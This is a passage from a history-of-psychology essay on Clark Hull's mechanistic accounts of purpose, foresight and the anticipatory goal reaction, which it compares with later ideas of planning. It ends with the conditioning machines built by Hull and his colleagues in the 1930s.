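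### What a plan might add

The word "plan" has several meanings. One is a representation of the outcome, something in the creature that stands for the result before it occurs. Miller, Galanter and Pribram made representation central to their theory. In *Images and Plans*, they contrasted the reflex theorists with psychologists who hold that an event's effect on behaviour depends on how the organism represents the event. According to Bloom's summary, they held that what people do depends on what they know and how they use that knowledge in a plan for acting.

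Hull's organism has no such representation. By the fourth cycle z stands at 1.9 and x at 1.4. These numbers are traces of past success and failure, so they give some information about how z has fared without indicating what z produces. z would stand at 1.9 whether it had brought food, water or an open door. A high number also does not always mean that an act works here, since x began at 3.0 and achieves nothing.

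A planner may also compare options before acting. The organism's acts compete on every trial, as when x at 2.1 narrowly beats y at 2.0. This resembles a comparison, but the outcome depends only on how strongly hunger evokes each act, not on where the act would lead. If somebody altered the box so that x gave a painful shock, a person who knew about the change and could compare results would avoid x. The organism would still make x first, and only the shock itself could change its habit.

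In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), Miller and his colleagues argued that something between the stimulus and the response must organise experience and monitor what happens. They defined a Plan, with a capital letter, as a hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism performs a series of operations, and they compared it to a computer program. It is hierarchical because a large step, such as making tea, contains smaller ones, such as boiling water.

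In *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, written in the 1970s, the computer scientist Earl Sacerdoti described a program that made plans of this kind. It planned a task at several levels of detail and represented the plan as a partial ordering, which specifies the order of actions only where it matters. Someone making tea has to boil the water before pouring it, but can fetch the cup any time before then. The program could give broader or more detailed instructions, depending on the user's competence. If something unexpected upset the plan, the program could resume planning from that point.

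Hull's organism makes x, x, y, x, y and z in its first cycle, but nothing inside it fixes this series in advance, because each response depends on the strengths at that moment. If y's strength were raised from 2.0 to 2.2 after the first trial, y would come next instead of x, and the rest of the series could change too. The organism also has no steps to arrange, since z alone solves the problem, whereas Köhler's ape had to fetch the long stick before it could reach the fruit. However, a fixed order is not enough for the kind of plan Hull had in mind, since a well-practised habit also runs in a fixed order. Miller and his colleagues counted habits and even instincts as Plans, so their definition is too broad to explain his distinction.

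Finally, a plan can be a settled commitment. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention differs from a desire because it settles what to do. Someone who wants to go to the cinema on Friday but also wants to stay at home has two desires and no plan. Once she decides on the cinema, she normally stops weighing the options, works out how to get there and turns down an invitation for the same evening. She can still change her mind, but she needs a reason to reconsider.

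Hull's organism keeps making z from the fourth cycle onwards, but this only looks like a settled decision, because z's strength has no effect until the hungry organism meets the problem again. Between cycles, the organism neither prepares to make z nor rejects other acts because they would interfere with z. Its persistence within a cycle isn't commitment either, since it repeats x only while x is the strongest response. Hunger connects the attempts, because it lasts until the reward comes, but it resembles one of Bratman's desires more than a decision about how to satisfy a desire.

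These features do not always occur together. A cook can follow a recipe without comparing it with others, and a chess player can compare several moves without committing to anything beyond the next one. Hull's organism has none of the four features, so he was right to deny it a plan, whichever of them he meant. In his later papers he tried to derive an early trace of the final response that guides the acts leading up to that response. This trace comes closest to a representation of the outcome.

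### Keys, habits and raindrops

Suppose a woman arrives at a dark house with three unfamiliar keys and tries one after another until the door opens. An onlooker sees persistence by varied response, much as in Hull's table, but she has a plan. She knows what she wants to happen, she has decided to try each key, and she remembers which ones have failed, so she needs at most three attempts. Hull's organism also has three responses, but it reaches the right one only on the sixth attempt. Its only record that response x has failed is that x's strength is somewhat lower, so it returns to x twice.

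The number of attempts is still a poor test of planning. Suppose that each failure removed nine-tenths of a response's strength and everything else stayed as in Hull's example. When x failed, it would drop from 3.0 to 0.3, so y would come next and drop from 2.0 to 0.2. By then x would have recovered only to 0.6, leaving z the strongest at 1.0. The organism would make each response once, like the methodical woman. An observer could tell them apart only by finding out what else they could do. If a neighbour called out that the lock needed the square key, the woman could go straight to it without having used it before, whereas the organism could do so only if it had already learned a suitable response to those words.

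Another visitor reads the labels on the keys and picks the one marked "front door". Choosing before acting suggests planning, but it can also come from habit. A porter who has opened the same door every morning for years may just associate the sight of the label with the movement of his hand. Somebody could test this by swapping the labels and telling him. If he was planning, he could allow for the change at once, whereas if he was acting only from habit, he would keep picking the old label until it failed. Psychologists later used a similar idea in experiments on animals, changing what an act led to and watching whether the animal adjusted. Whether someone tries keys or reads labels is therefore not enough to show whether he has a plan.

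Habits cause another difficulty for Hull's description. A cat that has escaped from the same box two dozen times may pull the loop within seconds. It looks more purposeful than a beginner, but it no longer shows persistence or variation, because its first act succeeds. The same is true of Hull's organism in the fourth cycle. The organism can still be called purposive in the sense that it would vary its acts again if z stopped working. By Hull's rules it would, as when the reward moves from z to y.

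In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, Hull recounts how Thorndike released cats for licking or scratching themselves. With practice, the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and the scratch to a brief wave of the paw. Hull reasoned that an ordinary scratch has to be long and hard enough to do its job, but this one only had to be seen by Thorndike, so a small movement presumably worked as well as a large one and took less energy. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the cat was giving a signal and knew that Thorndike needed only a glimpse. But a cat with a plan might have saved energy in the same way, so the smaller movements do not settle whether it had one.

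The American behaviourist Albert Weiss used a much simpler example, which Hull quoted with admiration in his 1936 address. Weiss supposed that every raindrop eventually reaches the sea, though it may first fall from leaf to leaf, sink into the soil and pass through a brook and a river. Calling the sea the drop's purpose, and each stage a means to it, would mean only that virtually every drop gets there. Weiss concluded that human behaviour "is merely a complication of the same factors".

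The raindrop regularly reaches the same end by different paths, but its path varies because hillsides vary. On the same slope under the same conditions, it would take the same course. Hull's organism can vary its response while its surroundings stay the same, and it improves with practice. The raindrop does not persist by varying its response, so it lacks even the undemanding kind of purposiveness that the organism has.

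A whole stream is a harder case because running water deepens its channel and still water leaves silt. Over the years, one course may prevail over others, somewhat as reward and failure select z. But by the standard Hull set for water settling in a hollow, this general resemblance would not make erosion and learning the same kind of process.

Hull took Weiss to mean that purposive behaviour ultimately derives from the same particles as everything else, not that splashing and evaporation explain thought. He contrasted Weiss with the physicist Arthur Eddington, who allowed that such materials might conceivably produce a "human machine interacting by reflexes with its environment", but not a rational and morally responsible man. Like Hull, Eddington granted simple behaviour to mechanism and treated a higher kind separately. But Eddington thought that physical principles could never account for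 the higher kind, whereas Hull thought that nobody had yet derived it from them. Hull complained that neither Weiss nor Eddington had offered a worked-out theory, and he admitted that none of his own thirteen theorems accounted for Eddington's responsible man. He did not give up the aim of deriving the higher kind, and Cordeschi quotes his last book, of 1952, in which he held that the complex automaticity of human behaviour "is quite as automatic and self-regulating as simple automaticity".

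### Trying acts out in an inner model

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett later made a related distinction in what he called the tower of generate and test. *Some different ways to think* outlines its four levels. Natural selection alone fixes how Darwinian creatures behave. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also change during their lives through trial, reward and punishment. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can try things out in their heads as well. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also learn through culture.

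In Dennett's scheme, Hull's organism is Skinnerian, because it has to perform x to discover that x is useless. A Popperian creature can reject some acts before it performs them, which, in Popper's words, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead" (quoted in Kerr 2006). To do this, it needs an inner environment that contains a good deal of information about the outer one. If x were a leap from a cliff, a Popperian creature could reject it beforehand, but Hull's organism would leap and die before it could try anything else.

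Dennett's distinction matches Hull's if a plan means representing and comparing outcomes, but not if it means ordering steps or making a commitment. A Popperian creature could imagine one jump, reject it, imagine another and make it, without arranging a series of steps or committing to anything beyond that jump. The woman with the unfamiliar keys has a plan but tests each key in the lock, as a Skinnerian creature would have to. The labelled keys fit Dennett's Gregorian level because somebody has already tried them and written down the results, so the visitor does not need to repeat the trials in the lock or in his head.

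Dennett and Hull tried in different ways to explain the higher kind of behaviour without introducing a different kind of cause. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, began with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, by which Valéry meant two parts of one inventor, one that makes up combinations and one that chooses among them. This is close to Hull's account of the puzzle box, where an organism produces varied responses and their results select one. Dennett could therefore explain thinking as selection inside the creature, among candidates it never has to act out.

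In his second 1930 paper, Hull instead described an organism that acquires an internal sequence parallel to events in the world. The sequence can run ahead of the events, so the organism can escape a danger before it arrives. This gives it a kind of foresight. But a Popperian creature must generate several alternatives and reject the bad ones, and a sequence that reproduces what usually happens does not do this by itself.

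Inner selection is only as good as the test it uses. An inner model that selected dangerous acts, such as jumping off a cliff, would be worse than none. Kerr (2006), in another note on Dennett, explains that feedback from the inner environment can be fixed or learned, and that learned feedback is faster and safer than trying acts out in the world. If the test is fixed, natural selection must have shaped it through the successes and failures of the creature's ancestors. If it is learned, the creature must have acquired it partly from acts that it or others actually performed.

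## Hull's mechanism for foresight and intention

In June 1930 Hull sent the *Psychological Review* his second paper of the year, *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, in which he tried to show that association could also produce foresight. The organism in his first paper has none, since it only makes whichever response is strongest at that moment. To prepare for future events, it would need an internal process that runs ahead of them.

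### An inner copy of events

Hull started by asking how one physical object could come to know the ways of another. He imagined a regular series of events in the outside world and a nearby organism that responds to each one. To take an invented example, a dog lies beside a heavy gate that sometimes swings in the wind. The dog pricks its ears when the latch clicks, turns its head when the hinge creaks, narrows its eyes when a draught blows, crouches when a shadow falls, and finally jumps aside when the gate hits it.

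At first the dog turns its head after pricking its ears only because the creak follows the click. But each movement produces a sensation that lasts until the next outside event evokes the next reaction. By redintegration, the sensation comes to evoke that reaction by itself. After enough repetitions, the feeling of pricked ears makes the dog turn its head, the feeling of the turned head makes it narrow its eyes, and so on. If the latch now clicks and somebody catches the gate, the dog may go through the whole series anyway. Hull said that the organism now carries "a kind of replica of this world segment", and that in this sense it knows the world.

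Hull defined foresight as a reaction to an event that may be coming but has not yet happened. The inner copy produces such a reaction if it runs faster than the events it copies. If the gate takes three seconds to swing and the dog's reactions take one, the dog jumps clear with two seconds to spare. Hull thought there was evidence that conditioned reactions tend to run ahead in this way. He added that an organism could also escape by attacking, if the attack interrupts the sequence before the harmful event.

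In his 1937 paper, Hull derived the same result without a chain of intermediate reactions, in Theorems VII and VIII. The click leaves a trace of activity in the dog's nervous system, which fades gradually but is still weakly present when the gate strikes and the dog jumps. This weak trace comes to evoke the jump. Hull assumed that a stronger trace of a stimulus will evoke whatever a weaker one does, and the trace is strongest just after the click, so next time the dog jumps almost at once. This dog has foresight by Hull's definition, but it has no inner copy of the creak, the draught or the shadow. So even on Hull's own principles, reacting early is not good evidence of such a copy.

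### Acts that serve only as stimuli

In Hull's 1930 account, only the jump gets the dog out of the way. When the inner series runs ahead of the gate, the turned head, narrowed eyes and crouch have no effect on what happens outside the dog. They matter only because each produces the stimulus for the next act, and without them the dog would never jump. Hull called such acts pure stimulus acts. He contrasted them with a step towards food, which also helps to evoke the next step but mainly brings the body nearer the food.

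As an experiment that anyone could do, Hull suggested asking people how they button a coat with one hand, which finger, if any, goes through the buttonhole, and what the last movement is. Most can say little at first. Those wearing a coat usually button it to find out. If they are warned not to, the hand often creeps to the usual place and goes through the movements by itself, and then they can describe the last one with some confidence. The earlier movements evoke the later ones, even though they fasten nothing. *Sensory Feedback Mechanisms in Performance Control* (Greenwald, 1970) gives a similar example. People who know a poem by heart probably take longer to produce a line the further down it comes, which suggests that they run through the earlier lines to reach it.

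Hull held that the pure stimulus act turned action into a rudimentary kind of thought. An organism with such acts can respond to absent things and to events that have not happened yet, so it is no longer a "passive reactor to stimuli from without". He regarded the acts as private symbols, distinct from the words people use to communicate and from the silent speech by which Watson had tried to explain thinking.

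A pure stimulus act does not have to accomplish anything, so it can shrink, as the licks and scratches of Thorndike's cats did. The hand that buttons an imaginary coat makes smaller movements than it would with a real button. In a footnote, Hull said it was conceivable, though hardly probable, that the movement could disappear altogether and leave only a trace in the nervous system. He said his hypothesis would fit either case.

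### Skipping steps

An organism saves more time and energy by leaving out useless acts than by merely shrinking them. But their omission was hard to explain with an association theory. According to what psychologists called the law of use, repeating a series should fix every step in it more firmly, including the useless ones.

Hull's solution was the persisting stimulus. He had noticed that people seem to drop steps more readily when they are acting with a strong purpose, and he defined the purpose mechanism as a core of stimuli that stays the same throughout a series of acts. Gondra found a note from years earlier, dated February 1926, in which Hull described a hungry animal's purpose as a persisting stimulus connected with every response on the way to food.

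The sensation left by one act comes to evoke only the act that follows it, whereas the persisting stimulus comes to evoke all of them. The acts therefore compete. Hull worked through a series of five, starting at the point where the organism has just made the first. These are the strengths he assumed for the others:

| Act | From the sensation left by the first act | From the persisting stimulus | Total |
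|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | – | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth | – | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth and last | – | 5 | 5 |

The second act has support from both sources, but its total is only 2 + 2 = 4, so the last act, with 5, occurs instead. The organism goes straight from the first act to the last, and the three in between drop out because nothing is left to evoke them. In the gate example, the dog would prick its ears and jump.

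The outcome depends on the strengths assumed. If the sensation left by the first act supported the second with a strength of 4 instead of 2, the second would total 6 and the organism would perform it next, as before. Hull also assumed that the persisting stimulus evokes acts more strongly the nearer they are to the end of the series. In 1930 he offered this as a guess that would be fairly easy to test. He added that most other uneven sets of strengths would also let the organism skip an act. In 1937 he made the assumption part of his second postulate, under which connections are stronger the closer they are to the reward.

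Hull used arithmetic to illustrate skipping. Someone asked to multiply 49 by 67 writes the numbers down, goes through the steps learned at school and arrives at 3,283. If asked again soon afterwards, the same person may say "3,283" without repeating the steps.

The example explains how behaviour can become quicker, but it counts against the idea that the organism has acquired a plan. Suppose the next question is 49 times 68. Somebody who understands what the first answer means can add 49 to it and get 3,332, while somebody who has only learned to say "3,283" in response to the first question has to go back to the steps. The shortened series is efficient because it leaves out the parts a person would need to adapt it.

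Hull's definition of the purpose mechanism was also too broad. His first example of a persisting stimulus was a strong red light that stays on. His others were a continuous grip on an instrument, knitted brows and, more typically, hunger pangs. By this definition, a lamp left on above a maze would be part of the rat's purpose, although the rat is not trying to do anything about the lamp.

### The anticipatory goal reaction

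Hull improved on the definition in a 1931 paper, "Goal Attraction and Directing Ideas Conceived as Habit Phenomena". According to Gondra, he had found the new mechanism in 1930 while trying to explain the Gestalt principle that goals attract. According to Greenwald's summary of the paper, Hull argued that an organism has as many purposes as goals, and many more goals than drives. A hungry rat that goes to one corner for bread and to another for seeds has two purposes but only one hunger, so hunger cannot distinguish them.

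The new mechanism also dealt with a problem created by skipping. If hunger evokes the last act of a series most strongly, a hungry rat should start to eat as soon as it enters the maze. It cannot chew and swallow food that is not there, but it can salivate while it runs. Hull proposed that when the whole final response conflicts with the acts that lead to it, a part that does not conflict with them, the anticipatory goal reaction, splits off and occurs earlier in the series. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, named salivation as the best-studied example and sexual arousal as another. He admitted that psychologists knew very little about how many such reactions there were.

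Theorem X of the 1937 paper states that an anticipatory goal reaction tends to bring about the reward it belongs to. The proof applies, for example, to a hungry rat that runs along an alley, turns left, pushes a flap, which uncovers food, and eats.

Salivating is a small part of eating. Unlike chewing and swallowing, which make up the large part, it doesn't need food and doesn't interfere with running. Hunger is present when the rat eats, so hunger comes to evoke salivation along with the rest of eating. Hunger is also present from the start of the run, so on later runs the rat salivates all the way along. Salivating produces the sensation of a wet mouth, which now accompanies the running, turning and pushing. Food follows each time, so the sensation comes to help evoke all three acts on later runs. The push uncovers the food, so salivating, itself a part of eating, has helped the rat to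 eat.

Hull concluded that the anticipatory goal reaction was "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". Several of his definitions depend on it:

- Behaviour is directed to a state of affairs if part of the response to that state appears throughout the behaviour and, as a stimulus, tends to evoke acts that lead to the whole response (Definition 10).
- Striving differs from seeking in that an intent, meaning the anticipatory goal reaction, directs all the varied acts to one reinforcing state of affairs (Definition 11).
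- A goal is the reinforcing state of affairs to which an intent may direct behaviour (Definition 12).
- An organism anticipates a state of affairs if part of the response to it is active throughout the behaviour leading there (Definition 13).
- Success is the end of striving in which the whole response occurs (Definition 14).

A rat whose wet mouth did not affect its running would anticipate food under Definition 10, but its running would not be directed to food under Definition 13. Under Definition 14, a rat that strives for bread and finds only seeds has not succeeded, even if seeds would satisfy its hunger. Hull used this to explain the kind of disappointment that Tinklepaugh's monkeys showed when they found the wrong food.

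By these definitions, which do not mention consciousness, the organism in Hull's first 1930 paper has no goal.

### How a future goal can cause a present act

Purposive behaviour seems to put the cause after the effect. A rat runs because of the food at the end, but it has not yet reached the food when it starts running. In 1930 Hull asked how an organism can react to an event that does not exist yet, since such an event cannot be a stimulus. Cordeschi, discussing McDougall, calls this the paradox of "causation from in front", and he presents the anticipatory goal reaction as Hull's answer.

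Suppose the rat finds food behind the flap on Monday and is back in the alley on Tuesday. Monday's meal can make it run, because that meal left hunger able to evoke salivation and the wet mouth able to help evoke running. On Tuesday, hunger makes the rat salivate, the wet mouth helps to make it run, and running brings it to the food. Each cause comes before its effect, so Tuesday's meal cannot cause the run that leads to it. The run seems to depend on the future only because Tuesday's meal resembles Monday's.

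This answer also explains cases where the rat finds no food. If somebody removes the food on Monday night, the rat will still run on Tuesday. Tuesday's meal can't cause that run, because there is no meal, so whatever directs the rat has to exist on Tuesday morning whether or not the food does.

McDougall could have agreed with this, since he thought the cause was the rat's present foresight of the meal, however dim, and not the meal itself. Both men believed that something present in the animal directs it to the goal. They disagreed about whether a bodily reaction, linked to past meals by association, is enough. Hull showed that behaviour can be directed to a future reward without a cause in the future, but not that nothing more is involved when a person acts for the sake of a result. The philosopher Charles Taylor later denied that such action could be explained in this way.

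Hull's mechanism also limits what can be a goal. Salivation can direct the rat to food because the rat has eaten before. Someone who sets out to build a boat to her own design has never responded to that boat, so no part of such a response can occur early and guide her. She has presumably responded to other boats, to drawings and to praise for good work, and a follower of Hull could try to explain her intention through these responses. But that would need a further theory of how old responses combine into an intention to make something new.

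### Several routes to one goal

Hull used the anticipatory goal reaction to explain how animals change their means while keeping the same end. His key idea was the habit-family hierarchy. He defined a habit family as two or more series of acts that the same stimulus can start and that all end in the same response. For example, someone who meets a pool of water on a footpath can go round it to the left or to the right. The two routes are alternatives because nobody can take both at once, and equivalent because each leads back to the path. The family is a hierarchy if one series is stronger than another. The shorter series is usually stronger because its first act is closer to the reward.

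Gondra traces the term to Hull's 1926 notebooks. Hull had repeated some of Köhler's experiments with a small child, and he noticed that once the child had begun to use the stick, it had a flexible set of habits. He wrote that "the only problem was to mobilise this 'family' of habits".

In Theorem XII, Hull argued that an organism with such a family will strive for its goal. The organism has learned two routes from the same starting point to the same food, and it prefers the first. When an obstacle blocks the first route, the tendency to take it goes unrewarded and weakens until the tendency to take the second is stronger, and the organism switches. During the original learning, the stimulus from the anticipatory goal reaction came to evoke the acts on both routes, so by Definition 10 the acts on both are directed to the food. By Definition 11, the organism is striving, because it met an obstacle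 and changed to another way of reaching the same end.

The proof is valid only in a rather weak sense. The organism changes routes because one tendency weakens and leaves another as the strongest, just as happens when the organism in the first 1930 paper gives up x and makes y. Hull establishes the change of route before he mentions the anticipatory goal reaction. The reaction allows him to call the behaviour striving, but an organism without it would also have changed routes.

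The anticipatory goal reaction explains more in Theorem XIII, where the organism is in an unfamiliar place but has learned two routes to food elsewhere. In the new place it finds food by trial and error, using acts like those of the first route. After a few runs, the new surroundings evoke the anticipatory goal reaction, which also evokes the tendency to make the acts of the second route. If something blocks the first route, the organism will try the second, although it has never done so there. Hunger could also evoke these acts if it was the drive in both places, but in the 1934 paper Hull allowed the drive to differ. When it does, the anticipatory goal reaction is the only link between the old habits and the new place.

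In a numerical example Hull gave in 1934, an animal has learned a short route and a long route to the same goal in open space. The stimulus from its anticipatory goal reaction evokes the first act of the short route with a strength of 8 and the first act of the long route with a strength of 4. In a new place, the animal happens to reach the goal a few times by the long route. This practice adds 0.5 from the new surroundings and 0.5 from the new drive, which raises the long route's strength to 5. As soon as the new surroundings evoke the anticipatory goal reaction, the animal takes the short route, because its strength of 8 is greater.

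He thought an older experiment by H. M. Johnson showed this. Two dogs blind since the first days of life, and one sighted dog, learned to open a box of food by lifting a latch. Johnson then turned the box so that the door was at a different corner. When the door was in its third position, the blind dogs were still going the long way round after 44 and 47 trials, while the sighted dog took the direct way after seven. Hull suggested that the sighted dog had built up a good family of routes by running about freely, and that the blind dogs had not. But there was only one sighted dog, and it may have just noticed where the door was.

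The theory also predicted errors. In the second part of *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), Hull considered a maze with several blind alleys, some pointing towards the food and some away from it. Once the sight of the maze evokes the anticipatory goal reaction, the rat starts to act on the routes it has learned in open space. An alley that points towards the food would be the start of a short route if it had no end wall, so rats should prefer these alleys to the others. They can only have this preference after learning where the food is, so for a period practice should make them enter such alleys more often.

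Hull explained how the rat eventually stops entering blind alleys. The wall stops it from continuing towards the food, and this frustration weakens its tendency to go forward, first at the wall and then further back. The rat turns round a little sooner each time, until it passes the entrance without going in. A longer alley needs more of these steps, so the rat should take longer to give up a long alley than a short one when both point towards the food. When both point away from it, Hull expected the rat to give up the long alley sooner.

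These predictions are valuable because nobody would guess such details from the statement that the rat wants the food. They also give "directed" a use beyond its definition. Hull remarked that a rat exploring at random would have no reason to avoid a blind alley after entering it, because the rat was not going anywhere in particular and so the wall would not frustrate it.

The whole account depends on the rat having already learned its routes. To test that assumption, Hull imagined raising rats in the dark in a hammock, with their legs hanging through onto a small treadmill. They would exercise without travelling anywhere, and he expected them to show less sense of direction than other rats.

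### How close the mechanism comes to a plan

The anticipatory goal reaction is the nearest thing in Hull's theory to a representation of an outcome. It differs from one goal to another, occurs before the goal is reached, and can be wrong. But it seems to represent very little. Salivation may distinguish bread from water, but it will probably be the same for bread in the left-hand room as in the right-hand room. Hull suggested that even a visual pattern might evoke some hidden, characteristic reaction. He needed many such reactions so that each goal could have its own.

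The reaction also does not put acts in order. By Theorem X, the stimulus it produces comes to evoke running, turning and pushing, much as hunger does. If anything, it favours the push, which is closest to the food. The rat runs first because the start of the alley evokes running, and turns next because it has reached the corner. The wet mouth supports all these acts at once, so it works more like a motive with a particular object than like a plan.

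The organism also does not compare outcomes. In the numerical example, the routes compete with strengths of 8 and 4, which reflect how far each was from a reward in the past. Suppose the two routes join just before the food, and the animal can see an obstacle blocking the shared stretch. Somebody with a plan would realise that the second route was useless too. Under Theorem XII, the animal would fail on the first route and then try the second.

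Cordeschi raises a related doubt about the inner copy of events, which he says could be no more than what Watson had called a chain reflex unless Hull defined it more closely. In a chain reflex, the bodily sensation from each movement sets off the next movement. A pianist might rely on such a chain to play a piece in the dark, but it would not let her work out how the piece would sound in another key.

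The description fits the first half of Hull's 1930 account exactly. The dog's pricked ears lead to the turned head, which leads to the narrowed eyes, and only these links hold the copy together. Hull defended his account by arguing that the principle of association that creates the chain also creates the persisting stimulus, which connects every part of the series with every other and lets the organism skip links. Cordeschi also quotes Hull's protest that, contrary to what readers of Watson supposed, he had never assumed that complex behaviour is built out of reflexes. Hull left that question open, and his working hypothesis was that the principles found in conditioning experiments also apply to higher behaviour.

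This fairly answers the charge that he had merely repeated Watson. But an organism that can skip links still has only a shorter version of the series it has been through, so the copy gives it no alternatives to choose between.

Hull tried to go further in a 1935 paper about how an organism could combine separately learned habits to solve a new problem, as Köhler's ape did with its two sticks. The psychologist J. A. Deutsch attacked this part of the theory in 1956 in "The Inadequacy of the Hullian Derivations of Reasoning and Latent Learning". Latent learning is learning that does not show in an animal's behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. The criticism is important because Hull had said that one could settle whether physical principles account for purposive behaviour by deriving the behaviour from them. If his derivations of reasoning fail, his principles have not yet accounted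 for reasoning.

Other psychologists, including Edwin Guthrie, relied on association as Hull did but disagreed with him about reward. In *The Psychology of Learning*, Guthrie set out to discover how far association can explain learning. He held that a stimulus and a movement become connected by occurring together. He thought a reward only protects this connection, without strengthening it, by taking the animal out of the situation before it can do something else there. This disagreement affects Hull's 1937 proofs, which require a reward close by, but not his earlier account of foresight. Greenwald points out that in 1930 and 1931 Hull assumed only that things become connected by occurring together.

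### Looking for the anticipatory reaction

Greenwald reviewed the experimental evidence in 1970. In the usual test, an animal learns to do something for a reward, such as pressing a bar for food, and separately learns that a signal, such as a tone, comes before food. The experimenter then sounds the tone while the animal is pressing the bar. If the tone evokes the anticipatory goal reaction, and that reaction helps to evoke pressing, the animal should press more.

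Animals generally behaved as the theory predicted. But the tone might just excite them, making them do more of whatever they were doing. To rule this out, experimenters had to show that a signal for a different outcome had less effect, and most had not tried. Two of the studies that did use different outcomes gave results unfavourable to the theory. Bower and Kaufman found that a signal for food increased the rate at which animals pressed a bar for water. LoLordo found that a signal for a loud noise strengthened a response animals had learned to avoid a shock.

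Greenwald concluded that there was no good evidence that the anticipatory goal reaction selects particular acts, as opposed to making an animal generally more or less active. This is a serious weakness for Hull, because he introduced the reaction to explain why an animal does what leads to one goal rather than another. If the reaction only changes how active the animal is, it explains that choice no better than hunger does.

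Another experiment raised the question of where the reaction occurs. Solomon and Turner paralysed dogs' muscles with a drug, then paired a signal with a shock. After the dogs recovered, the signal made them perform a response they had learned earlier to avoid shocks. Their muscles could not have made even a small anticipatory movement during the pairing. Greenwald says a supporter of Hull would have to suppose that the reaction took place in the glands and internal organs, or that it did not have to occur outside the brain at all. In the latter case, it would no longer make sense to say that sensations from the reaction guide the animal.

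Hull had allowed for this possibility in a 1930 footnote, since he thought a pure stimulus act might conceivably shrink to a trace in the nervous system. But the change would weaken his theory considerably. An experimenter can measure salivation before the animal reaches the food. If the reaction leaves no sign outside the brain, an experimenter without access to the brain can only infer it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

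## The learning machines of 1929 to 1938 and what they show

The builder of a machine knows what is inside it, while a psychologist studying a dog has to infer what happens inside the animal. Hull had begun to use this advantage before he wrote his papers on foresight. In 1929 he and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced in *Science* a device that behaved in some respects like Pavlov's dog. They reasoned, in a passage Cordeschi quotes, that if lifeless devices could perform the essential functions of the conditioned reflex, it should be possible to organise them into systems that showed "true trial and error learning with intelligent selection", and learning would then depend on living matter no more than flight does.

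McDougall counted improvement on later occasions among the marks of purpose, and in Cordeschi's summary he objected in principle that nobody could build a machine that modified its behaviour on the basis of memory. Taken literally, this was already false, because a piece of iron stays magnetised after the magnet has gone, so its effect on a compass needle today depends on what happened to it yesterday. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and in 1931 the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky proposed that learning was a form of it. McDougall's claim is interesting only if it concerns changes that make later behaviour more successful. To refute that claim, a machine would have to do something badly and then do it better because of what had happened the first time.

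The psychologist J. M. Stephens also published a mechanical explanation of the law of effect in 1929. He wanted to judge theories that explained learning in terms of nerves, so he asked whether anyone could build what they described. To his surprise, some of them offered "startling possibilities of mechanical synthesis". He then tried to use only explanations of animal learning that could also work in a machine. This rule is sensible even for someone who does not disagree with McDougall, because an explanation that an engineer cannot build from has probably left out a step.

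### Conditioning with mercury and storage cells

Baernstein and Hull published the full design of their device in 1931. A lamp stands for the dog's saliva, one push button stands for food in the mouth, and the other buttons stand for neutral signals such as a bell. The device's memory consists of U-shaped tubes containing mercury and toluene, a liquid that expands when heated. When a heating wire warms a tube, the toluene pushes the mercury up until it touches a contact and closes a circuit. When the tube cools, the mercury falls and the circuit opens.

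Cordeschi explains the device with a simplified circuit that has two tubes. Pressing the food button lights the lamp immediately. Pressing the bell button does not, but holding it down for a couple of seconds warms the first tube until it closes. Pressing the food button then lights the lamp and also sends current through the first tube to the heater of the second. The mercury in the second tube rises until it touches a wire from the bell button. After that, the bell button lights the lamp by itself until the second tube cools.

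The first tube therefore keeps a short record that the bell has rung, and the second keeps a longer record that food came soon afterwards. The second tube can warm only if both buttons are pressed. The device responds to the pairing of two events, the essential feature of Pavlov's experiment.

The machine was less successful at imitating redintegration, the principle that each part of a group of stimuli comes to evoke the response by itself. If the operator presses two signal buttons together, such as the bell and a light, and then the food button, either signal will afterwards turn on the lamp, as the principle predicts. But the wires from both signals hang in the same tube, one a little lower than the other. If the operator trains the machine with the bell alone and heats the tube long enough, the mercury reaches the light's wire too, and the light button will turn on the lamp even though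 it was not used in the training.

Pavlov had a different explanation for why an untrained signal works, which he called irradiation and later psychologists called stimulus generalisation. A dog that has learned to salivate to one signal will also salivate, more weakly, to others. Baernstein and Hull's device reproduces this weaker response, because a resistor on the light's circuit dims the lamp. The behaviour therefore fits both redintegration and irradiation. Someone who saw only the buttons and the lamp after joint training could not tell which principle the machine embodied, but the wiring shows that it was not redintegration.

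The circuit that Hull published with Robert Krueger in 1931 corrected this fault. Each signal has its own storage cell, a rechargeable battery that starts uncharged. The cells charge when the operator presses the signals and the food button together, which corresponds to learning. They discharge when the signals come without food, as in extinction, and partly recover after a rest. If the operator trains the circuit with two signals at once and then tests each alone, the two light the lamp equally brightly, but less brightly than they do together. Generalisation arises separately, because some of the current that charges one signal's cell leaks through a resistor to the cells of others.

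In 1930 A. Walton published a learning machine that he intended mainly for demonstrations to first-year students, not as part of an argument about the mind. Krueger and Hull, however, ended their paper with a list of what machines still needed: a persisting stimulus, an anticipatory goal reaction, and a way of responding to a particular combination of stimuli rather than to its parts.

Rashevsky attempted the last of these in the same year, though only on paper. In his design, a sound sends pressure waves down an air-filled pipe and moves the pointers of three gauges. Each pointer switches in one of its own three conditioning units, which are much like Baernstein's, so a given sound joins three of the nine units in one of 27 possible chains. After the operator conditions the units in one chain, only a sound that selects the same three will complete the circuit and light the bulb. Rashevsky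 thought that a more complex machine might learn a natural language, though it would take "extraordinary expense and work".

### Two lamps and three magnets

In 1933 George Bennett and Lewis Ward, two researchers at Yale, described a circuit that, unlike a device with only one response, has alternatives to choose between. Its responses are two lamps that never light at the same time. The operator conditions the circuit by turning on switches that stand for the various stimuli, and afterwards it lights one lamp or the other. Bennett and Ward compared it to an extremely simple puzzle box with two alternatives, and expected similar methods to eventually reproduce maze learning.

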